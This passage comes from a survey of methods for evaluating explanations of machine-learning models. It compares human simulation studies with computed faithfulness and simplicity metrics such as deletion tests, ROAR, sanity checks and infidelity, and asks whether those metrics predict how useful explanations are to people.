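| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 4.6 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 5.1 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant, the one for LIME on incomes and the one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even these are weak evidence, because twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one significant result on average if no explanation had any effect. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects, since the margins of error were 8 to 13 points.

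One of the edited reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The original called a film "bittersweet", and the network classified it as positive. The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Anchors had explained the original prediction with a single condition, that the review contained the word "bittersweet", which gave the students no information about a review without that word. Only 7 of the 13 answers to this question were right after the students had seen explanations from the various methods.

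### Rules or weights?

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger test in which people made the edits themselves. The 340 participants tried to predict the outputs of two neural networks, one that graded wines and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Some participants saw the weights of a linear surrogate, some a small decision tree, and others a mixture of the two. Everyone answered some questions with the explanation in view and others without it.

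People who could see the tree correctly predicted the network's output 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wines. When they had to rely on memory, they were right 64% of the time for both. People who had been shown weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them.

Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember than rules. The wine results support this, since people who had learned the weights scored 72% from memory. The mushroom results have another possible explanation. People scored only 66% even with the weights in front of them, so they may have learned little from the weights. A group that never saw any explanation would have settled the question, but the study didn't include one.

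In the counterfactual task, participants changed one property of a wine or mushroom to try to change the network's answer. With wines, they succeeded 44% of the time if they had learned from weights and 27% if they had learned from a tree. With mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

Some of these failures occurred because the surrogates didn't match the networks perfectly. They agreed on 90% of the test cases, but didn't switch answers at exactly the same points. Someone could follow the tree correctly, move a value just past the tree's threshold, and find that the network's answer stayed the same. The score therefore depends on both how well people understood the tree and how closely the tree matched the network.

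### Do simple models help people notice mistakes?

Predicting a model's output is useful partly because it might help people notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 laypeople in four experiments, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

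price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments, and almost all the predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely, because its estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

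The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though they had the information they needed to notice the problem.

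In the third experiment, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, which fits their results. They suggest that software should warn users about unusual cases and hide a model's workings until someone asks for them.

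Someone may know exactly what a model will predict and still not realise that the prediction is badly wrong, so a good score on forward simulation is not evidence that people will catch errors.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, people guess a model's prediction after seeing an explanation of that prediction. This can make the task trivial. LIME, for example, usually displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that tested people on the same examples they had seen explained, and avoided the problem by explaining some examples and testing people on others.

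Not all later studies have followed them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked participants to predict a classifier's output on a text while looking at an explanation of that output. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to one class compared with another, so participants could probably find the answer by checking which class the concepts supported more.

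A test can include explanations of the test cases without giving away the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people a series of curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether a certain part of the curve was a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that part without indicating whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to know what to look for.

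People can also ignore the explanation and do the model's job themselves. In the 2025 study, the classifiers labelled 80% to 90% of the texts correctly, so a participant who labelled every text correctly would have matched the classifier just as often. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, so this strategy works no better than guessing. Tasks about invented subjects, such as aliens or unlabelled curves, also prevent it. Language models that stand in for human participants can bypass explanations too, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

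To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers need to know how well people do without it. Hase and Bansal compared each student's scores before and after seeing the explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations alone. But the students had also seen the examples and answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

A separate control group avoids this. In the *VisionLogic* (2025) experiment on image classifiers, one group never saw explanations, and everyone took the final test without them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment that also included a group given uninformative explanations, to check whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention. This group predicted the classifier's outputs less well than people who saw no explanation.

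### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People's ratings of an explanation don't reliably show whether it helped them. Hase and Bansal's students gave the combined explanations the second-highest rating on the income data, although these explanations improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. The researchers also found no evidence in individual answers that students did better when they had rated an explanation more highly.

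In the alien experiments, workers gave better ratings to questions they answered faster. Lage and colleagues warn that this may be because finishing faster raised the workers' hourly pay. In the first apartment experiment, people reported being a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the simple formula than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment.

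One remedy is to measure what people can do and report their ratings separately, as opinions, but correct predictions don't guarantee understanding either. In the curve experiment, people shown completely accurate heatmaps predicted the AI's answer correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI was detecting, only 14 of these 51 people mentioned peaks or valleys. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. A simulation test can check for this with little extra effort by asking people to state the rule in their own words.

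Other groups saw less accurate heatmaps, and when only 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place, predictions were barely better than guessing. People's ratings matched their performance only in the group with fully accurate heatmaps. This is a serious weakness of ratings, because real users rarely know whether an explanation is accurate.

### Laypeople instead of experts

Laypeople may react to explanations differently from the experts they stand in for. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Wrong explanations made everyone less accurate, especially people who knew little about birds. A test with laypeople could therefore overstate how much wrong explanations would harm specialists' accuracy.

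Tests on invented topics stop people from using outside knowledge. This makes the experiment better controlled, but a doctor would use that knowledge to reject a bad explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartment prices partly because many people have thought about buying a home, but they still warn that doctors or data scientists might behave differently.

The participants may not be typical laypeople either. Lage and colleagues analysed only 41% of the people they recruited, and Rawshan and colleagues turned away 300 people who failed questions about the explanations, nearly as many as they kept. These checks remove people who aren't paying attention, but also people who find the explanations confusing, so the results apply to people who can learn to use an explanation from a short tutorial. A researcher who wants to claim more could repeat the most important comparison with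 a small group of experts.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A test can't separate good explanations from bad ones if people do equally well with both. This is a particular risk with photographs, because people can often recognise what is in them without help. *Sparks of Explainability* describes one experiment with huskies and wolves, and another with a harder set of images that untrained people would struggle to classify. Measuring time as well as accuracy also helps. Lage and colleagues would have found almost no differences between their rules if they had measured only accuracy.

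A very hard task causes the same problem. In the curve experiment, people had only the heatmap to rely on, and many did no better than chance even when it was perfect. Scores in the perfect-heatmap group split into two clusters, one of people who had worked out the pattern and one of people who were guessing. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%, and the averages were too close to chance to separate the groups. A small pilot study can show whether a task is too easy or too hard before researchers run the full experiment.

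### Interpretable models that people can't simulate

Hase and Bansal treat a model as interpretable if people can predict its behaviour. This definition would exclude the Linux source code, which Zhang and colleagues count as interpretable.

The two standards can conflict over much smaller models. The eight-feature apartment model was linear, and most taxonomies would class it as interpretable by design. Yet people who saw its full formula were worse at predicting its output than any other group, including those who couldn't see how the model worked. Anyone with a calculator and enough patience could have worked out the output exactly, but few people will do that for a dozen apartments in an online study. Whether a model counts as simulatable therefore depends on how much time and help people have.

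Simulation tests also miss some benefits of being able to read a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that their model would misprice, and found them by looking at its weights and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers could predict the error from the same formula that made participants less likely to correct it. To measure this benefit, an experiment would have to give people time to study a model and ask them to find its faults rather than guess its next output.

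## What do functionally-grounded tests compute, and which can be trusted?

Functionally-grounded tests use a computed proxy instead of people. Most measure either an explanation's simplicity or its faithfulness to the model. Simplicity can be measured from the explanation alone, for example by how many rules it contains, how deep a tree is, or how few features it uses (its sparsity).

An explanation can be simple or faithful without being both. A decision tree with no splits that flags every payment is as simple as a tree can be, but it describes the bank's network badly. A complete list of a network's outputs is perfectly faithful, but for twenty yes-or-no inputs it would have more than a million lines.

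### Two meanings of "functionally-grounded"

Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples, a more accurate model of a type already shown to be interpretable and a sparser model. Both belong with the tests of simplicity. If the simple model makes the predictions itself, neither example requires a faithfulness check, because the model is not being used to explain another one.

Later authors gave "functionally-grounded" another meaning. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanations for language-processing networks, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) say they use Doshi-Velez and Kim's terminology. But they define functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model, which they note most people call faithfulness. They also describe explanations themselves as more or less functionally-grounded. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the term only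 for tests, and it covered any test without human participants.

| Test | Meaning in 2017 | Meaning in Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the questions in a tree | functionally-grounded | not functionally-grounded, because it ignores the model |
| Removing features and running the model again | functionally-grounded | functionally-grounded |
| Asking volunteers to predict the model's output | human-grounded | human-grounded, although the result also depends on faithfulness |

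A reader who knows only the later meaning of "functionally-grounded" could mistake a paper that counted rules for one that tested faithfulness. Someone who knows only the 2017 meaning could also be misled. Madsen and colleagues report criticism of integrated gradients for not being functionally-grounded, which this reader would take to mean that nobody had tested the method by computer, when in fact it had done badly in such a test.

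The two meanings also need different validation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that experiments with people should validate a proxy first makes sense for simplicity but not for faithfulness, because people can't see what a network computed. Researchers have to check a faithfulness metric on models whose workings they already know. The 2017 meaning is more useful to keep, because "faithfulness" already clearly names the other.

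### Which metrics go with which explanations?

Zhang and colleagues think it is hardly possible to compare the interpretability of different types of explanation, so they list metrics for each type separately.

| Type of explanation | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and trees | number of rules, conditions per rule, depth of the tree | simplicity |
| Hidden semantics | overlap between a unit and a labelled concept, as in Network Dissection | match with human concepts |
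| Attribution | fall in performance when the top-ranked features are removed, with or without retraining | faithfulness |
| Attribution | entropy | simplicity |
| Attribution | smoothness | stability |
| Examples | none listed | |

Zhang et al. add that the size of a set of rules measures only how efficiently someone can interpret it, and that pictures made by activation maximisation have no good metric yet. The gap for explanations by example is easier to fill than their list implies, because Koh and Liang had already tested the faithfulness of their influence estimates directly by comparing them with the results of retraining the model.

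Entropy measures how widely an attribution spreads its credit. If the scores are shares pᵢ that add up to 1, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and lower entropy counts as better. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gave shares of (2/3, 1/3), which have an entropy of 0.92. The Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) score better, with an entropy of 0.81. But (0, 1) would score better than both, with an entropy of zero, even though it gives all the credit to x₂ and removing x₂ has no effect on the output. As with the number of rules, a good score is useful only if the explanation is also faithful.

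### The deletion test

A deletion test replaces input features with a neutral value, such as zero, one at a time, starting with the feature that an attribution ranks highest and continuing until none are left. It runs the model again after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of outputs is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

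For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 0.5), zeroing x₁ leaves an output of 0.5, while zeroing x₂ leaves it at 1.

| Order of removal | Outputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The test therefore gives better scores to attributions that rank x₁ first. But it gives the same score to (2/3, 1/3), (0.75, 0.25) and even (1000, 1), because all three produce the same order of removal. The plain gradient is zero for both inputs, so it provides no order to test.

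Another check does use the size of the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as testing whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and point out that methods with the completeness property pass trivially. In the example, (2/3, 1/3), (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1) all pass.

A bigger problem is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Greying out thousands of pixels in a photograph may lower a network's output just because of this mismatch, so the drop doesn't prove that the missing pixels were important.

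### Deletion with retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new network on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
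3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution. The test compares each method with a random ranking and with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Neither of these controls uses the network.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy began to fall early, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

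They then tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered data sets. These are the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% |
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
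| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4% |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute the gradient for 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared then scores each pixel by the average of its squared gradients, and VarGrad scores it by the variance of its gradients.

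Hooker and colleagues report that, at every level of removal, three popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. In their own figures, however, guided backpropagation beat the random ranking by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on all three collections when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

The results also show how misleading deletion without retraining can be. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5% because most of the information was still in the images.

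### What ROAR gets wrong

ROAR evaluates a newly trained network, not the one being explained. Suppose two inputs are always identical in the data and the original network uses only the first. A faithful attribution gives the first input all the credit. But if ROAR removes that input, the new network can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the test wrongly suggests that the attribution chose an unimportant input.

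Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing different shares of the features, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This only partly answers the objection, because a faithful attribution may rank the unused copy last, and then accuracy drops only after nearly all the features are removed.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed more scattered pixels. This may help explain VarGrad's success, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. ROAR is therefore better evidence of where the information in an image lies than of what the original network used.

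ROAR also seems to reward blurred maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that one method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in ROAR, and that smoothing its maps was enough to make it match Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a successor called ROAD.

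ROAD addresses a different flaw, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If an attribution removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. ROAD fills the hole with values interpolated from the rest of the image plus some noise, and doesn't retrain the network. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this works only for images. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), two newer methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to make the evaluation more robust to the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates.

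### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not alter the input. An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned.

In the weight test, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output and working back toward the input. After each layer, they compute a new saliency map and compare it with the original. In the label test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network classifies new images no better than chance. They compare its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

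The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps for an ImageNet network barely changed however many of its layers were randomized, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on how the maps are compared. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation remained similar. When they included the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. They explain that both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

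Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method works. A program that scored pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass both. The gradient also passed, but it did worse than a random ranking in ROAR. Adebayo and colleagues rightly present the tests as a way to reject unsuitable methods.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on images that contain both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided backpropagation's original failure still stands for ordinary photographs, so it would be unwise to use the method to debug an ImageNet classifier.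 But that failure doesn't show that its maps are unrelated to the network in every task.

### Smoothness

Montavon and colleagues wanted similar inputs to have similar explanations. Max-sensitivity measures this as the largest change in the explanation that any small change to the input can cause. Local stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input.

Suppose the input to min(x₁ + x₂, 1) changes from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51), which takes the sum just past the cap. The gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 0), while integrated gradients changes only from (0.50, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505). The size of the change in the explanation divided by the size of the change in the input is about 71 for the gradient and 0.8 for integrated gradients.

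The gradient's jump is correct, because the function stops responding at the cap. An explanation that is always (1, 1) would be perfectly smooth but contain no information about the input. Subhash and colleagues warn that limiting local stability makes explanations insensitive to all small changes, including ones that alter the prediction. Smoothness helps someone compare explanations of similar cases, but it can't show that any of them is faithful.

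The metrics may not even detect instability. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and a version that uses the average change. Explanations taken directly from a decision tree scored perfectly on both, as expected. But when the explanations and predictions were random noise, neither metric detected the instability.

### What should replace a removed feature?

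The result of a deletion test depends on the value that replaces each removed feature. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 1). Replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 0.3, and replacing x₂ with zero changes it by 1, so x₂ seems more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for x₁ as for x₂.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. If zeros replace the removed features, gradient times input and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient does. A researcher can therefore decide which method scores best by choosing the replacement.

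They found the same instability in an ImageNet network, where the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the replacement. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike real photographs. None of the replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Most weren't neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of the replacement. They propose generating a replacement image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but every network needs its own replacement.

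A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two, which is especially important there because its method directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. A high score on those curves shows that the optimisation worked, but only a different metric can provide independent evidence that the attributions are faithful.

Other kinds of explanation have similar problems. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that deleting a concept, such as stripes, can produce inputs on which the model behaves unpredictably. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that these tests can be unfair to some methods because attributions differ in how much information they remove. It adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

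### Testing the metrics on known models

Researchers have many metrics to choose from. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts more than 30 in one software toolkit, Quantus. Different metrics often disagree. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, found that two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two metrics for written explanations by language models. On one set of questions, the two metrics gave opposite results 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each result were a coin toss.

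Applying a metric to a model whose true explanation is known can show whether the metric is wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. They took each image's explanation directly from its path through the tree, then tested whether four metrics would give that explanation a perfect score.

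| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first two metrics measure whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the output. Region perturbation is a deletion test on patches of the image, and infidelity measures the error in using the attribution to predict changes in the output. Replacing pixels with black creates stranger images when the background is textured, which probably explains why three of the four scores got worse.

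Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. Their "true" explanation scores each pixel by how much the tree's splits on it helped to sort the training images. This isn't the same as how much changing the pixel changes the output, so some of the low scores the metrics gave this explanation may have been correct. Region perturbation also shouldn't be expected to give a perfect score of 1. In the running example, even the best order of removal lowers the output by only 0.5 on average. The sharp difference between the two backgrounds is more convincing, because the researchers obtained the explanations in the same way for both.

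Researchers can use a linear model's weights as the true explanation, but several common metrics can still miss large differences in importance, as the deletion test can. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that these metrics can give an explanation the same score whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or any other positive pair with the first larger.

"True explanation" can also mean either the features that determine the right answer in the data or those that the model uses, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) explains. If a network identifies zebras by their captions, a map that marks the caption is faithful, even though the animal determines the right answer. The paper's framework uses artificial data from which a program can remove a feature without creating unrealistic inputs.

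*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models so that researchers know which of two explanations is more faithful. It then counts how often a metric rates that explanation as more faithful. With this method, researchers don't have to define a perfect score, and they can easily identify a metric that does no better than chance.

### Metrics can disagree about a model that is fully understood

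Knowing the model doesn't always settle which attribution is best. Infidelity, a metric that Yeh and colleagues proposed, is

average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where I is a change to the input and φ is the attribution, expressed per unit of change. The result depends on which changes the researcher includes. The table gives the infidelity of four attributions for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 0.5). Lower is better.

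| Attribution | Tiny changes only | Each feature removed alone | The same, plus both removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| Removing one feature at a time (0.5, 0) | above 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients (0.67, 0.33) | above 0 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) | above 0 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

A different attribution does best in each column, because the choice of changes decides which question the attribution has to answer.

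Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreement is normal because "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. Someone still has to decide which inputs to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two metrics. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the selected features remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed (higher is better).

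Suppose a lender's model adds 0.6 to an applicant's risk score if she has low income, high debt or both, and 0.4 if she has missed a payment. An applicant with all three problems scores 1, and the lender has to name one reason for refusing her.

| Reason given | Score with only this problem | Sufficiency | Score without this problem | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
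| Missed payment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Naming low income scores better on sufficiency, and naming the missed payment scores better on comprehensiveness. Naming all three problems would score best on both, so a fair comparison also has to limit explanation length.

Comprehensiveness is the better guide for an applicant who wants to know which single change would lower her score, because a higher income alone wouldn't lower it. An auditor who wants to know how much risk the model assigns to low income by itself needs sufficiency.

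US lenders face a version of this choice because the law requires them to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure, which picks the reasons with the highest average contribution according to a type of Shapley value. They found that the legal setting justified some of the choices in the procedure but did not settle others.

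## Do the cheaper tests predict whether explanations help in real work?

Faithfulness metrics can disagree even about a model that researchers fully understand, so the scores alone can't show which metric to trust. Researchers can instead check which metric best predicts how well people perform when they use the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such comparisons between all three levels of evaluation.

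So far, computed scores have mostly failed to predict how well people do with explanations, and a simplified task failed to predict which explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes. But in several of these experiments explanations barely helped anyone, so there was little difference for the tests to predict.

### Do more faithful explanations teach people more?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods with 1,150 online workers and three image classifiers. One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third was an ImageNet network that often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

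In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers and heatmaps from one method. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps so that the maps could not reveal the answers. One comparison group studied the images without heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

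| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Whatever stands out | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion (drop in score when a patch is covered) | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

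Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then computed a deletion score for each method on each classifier. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. With only six methods per classifier, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The result is evidence against using deletion scores to predict usefulness, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

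They suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the network's output, but not what about those parts matters. A map can mark a fox's ear without showing which shape of ear indicates a kit fox. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the marked regions looked similar in both classes. The idea is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results of only three tasks, so it still needs to be tested separately.

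Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers compared participants' accuracy with three metrics of how well the heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object.

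The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for another heatmap method, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds. The metrics measured whether the map marked the object and did not test whether it was faithful to the classifier.

The correlations may also be low because the measurements were noisy. Only about two people judged each photograph with each type of map. If people's true rate of correct answers averaged 80% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance variation in two answers per photograph would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.25. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the data therefore fit a moderate relationship almost as well as a weak one.

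### When the human test is the misleading one

A metric can disagree with people's performance for reasons other than a flaw in the metric. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 people to tell happy faces from angry ones in partly hidden pictures. They revealed the pixels ranked highest by attributions from a network trained to recognise emotions, starting with the top 5% and ending with the top 60%.

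People recognised the emotions best with guided backpropagation, next best with LRP and worst with the plain gradient. When the researchers gave the same partly hidden pictures to the network, no method was clearly best. They conclude that automated metrics don't represent what matters to people.

However, guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights, and its maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Edges make a face easy to recognise, so people could have done well in this experiment without learning anything about the network. A metric that agreed with the participants' ranking might have been worse at measuring faithfulness.

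Ratings are an even weaker standard, because people often give high ratings to explanations that don't help them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common metrics for counterfactual explanations agreed only weakly with people's ratings of quality, and that combining several metrics didn't reliably help. This matters to a company that wants its customers to like its explanations, but a metric could disagree with the ratings and still predict performance.

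### Changing only the correctness

Baer and colleagues point out another drawback of comparing existing methods. The methods' heatmaps differ in sparsity and appearance as well as in faithfulness, so any of these differences could explain why people do better with one method than another. In their own experiment, which used curves and an imaginary AI, Baer and colleagues kept the heatmap format the same and varied only how much of the highlighting was in the right place.

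People predicted the AI's answers less well when 70% of the highlighting was correct than when all of it was. Reducing the correct share to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The errors reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern at all, rather than lowering everyone's score by the same amount.

This is the best evidence that faithfulness affects how much people learn from an explanation. It may also explain why comparisons of existing methods find so little difference. If two methods are both above or both below the level of faithfulness at which people can work out the pattern, the more faithful one will have no visible advantage. But the experiment doesn't validate any faithfulness metric, because Baer and colleagues set the correctness themselves instead of estimating it for a trained network.

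### From predicting an AI to making a decision

Even if a metric predicted how well people can anticipate a model's output, people rarely have to do that at work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to decisions. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and an imaginary AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage.

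The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were given both the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
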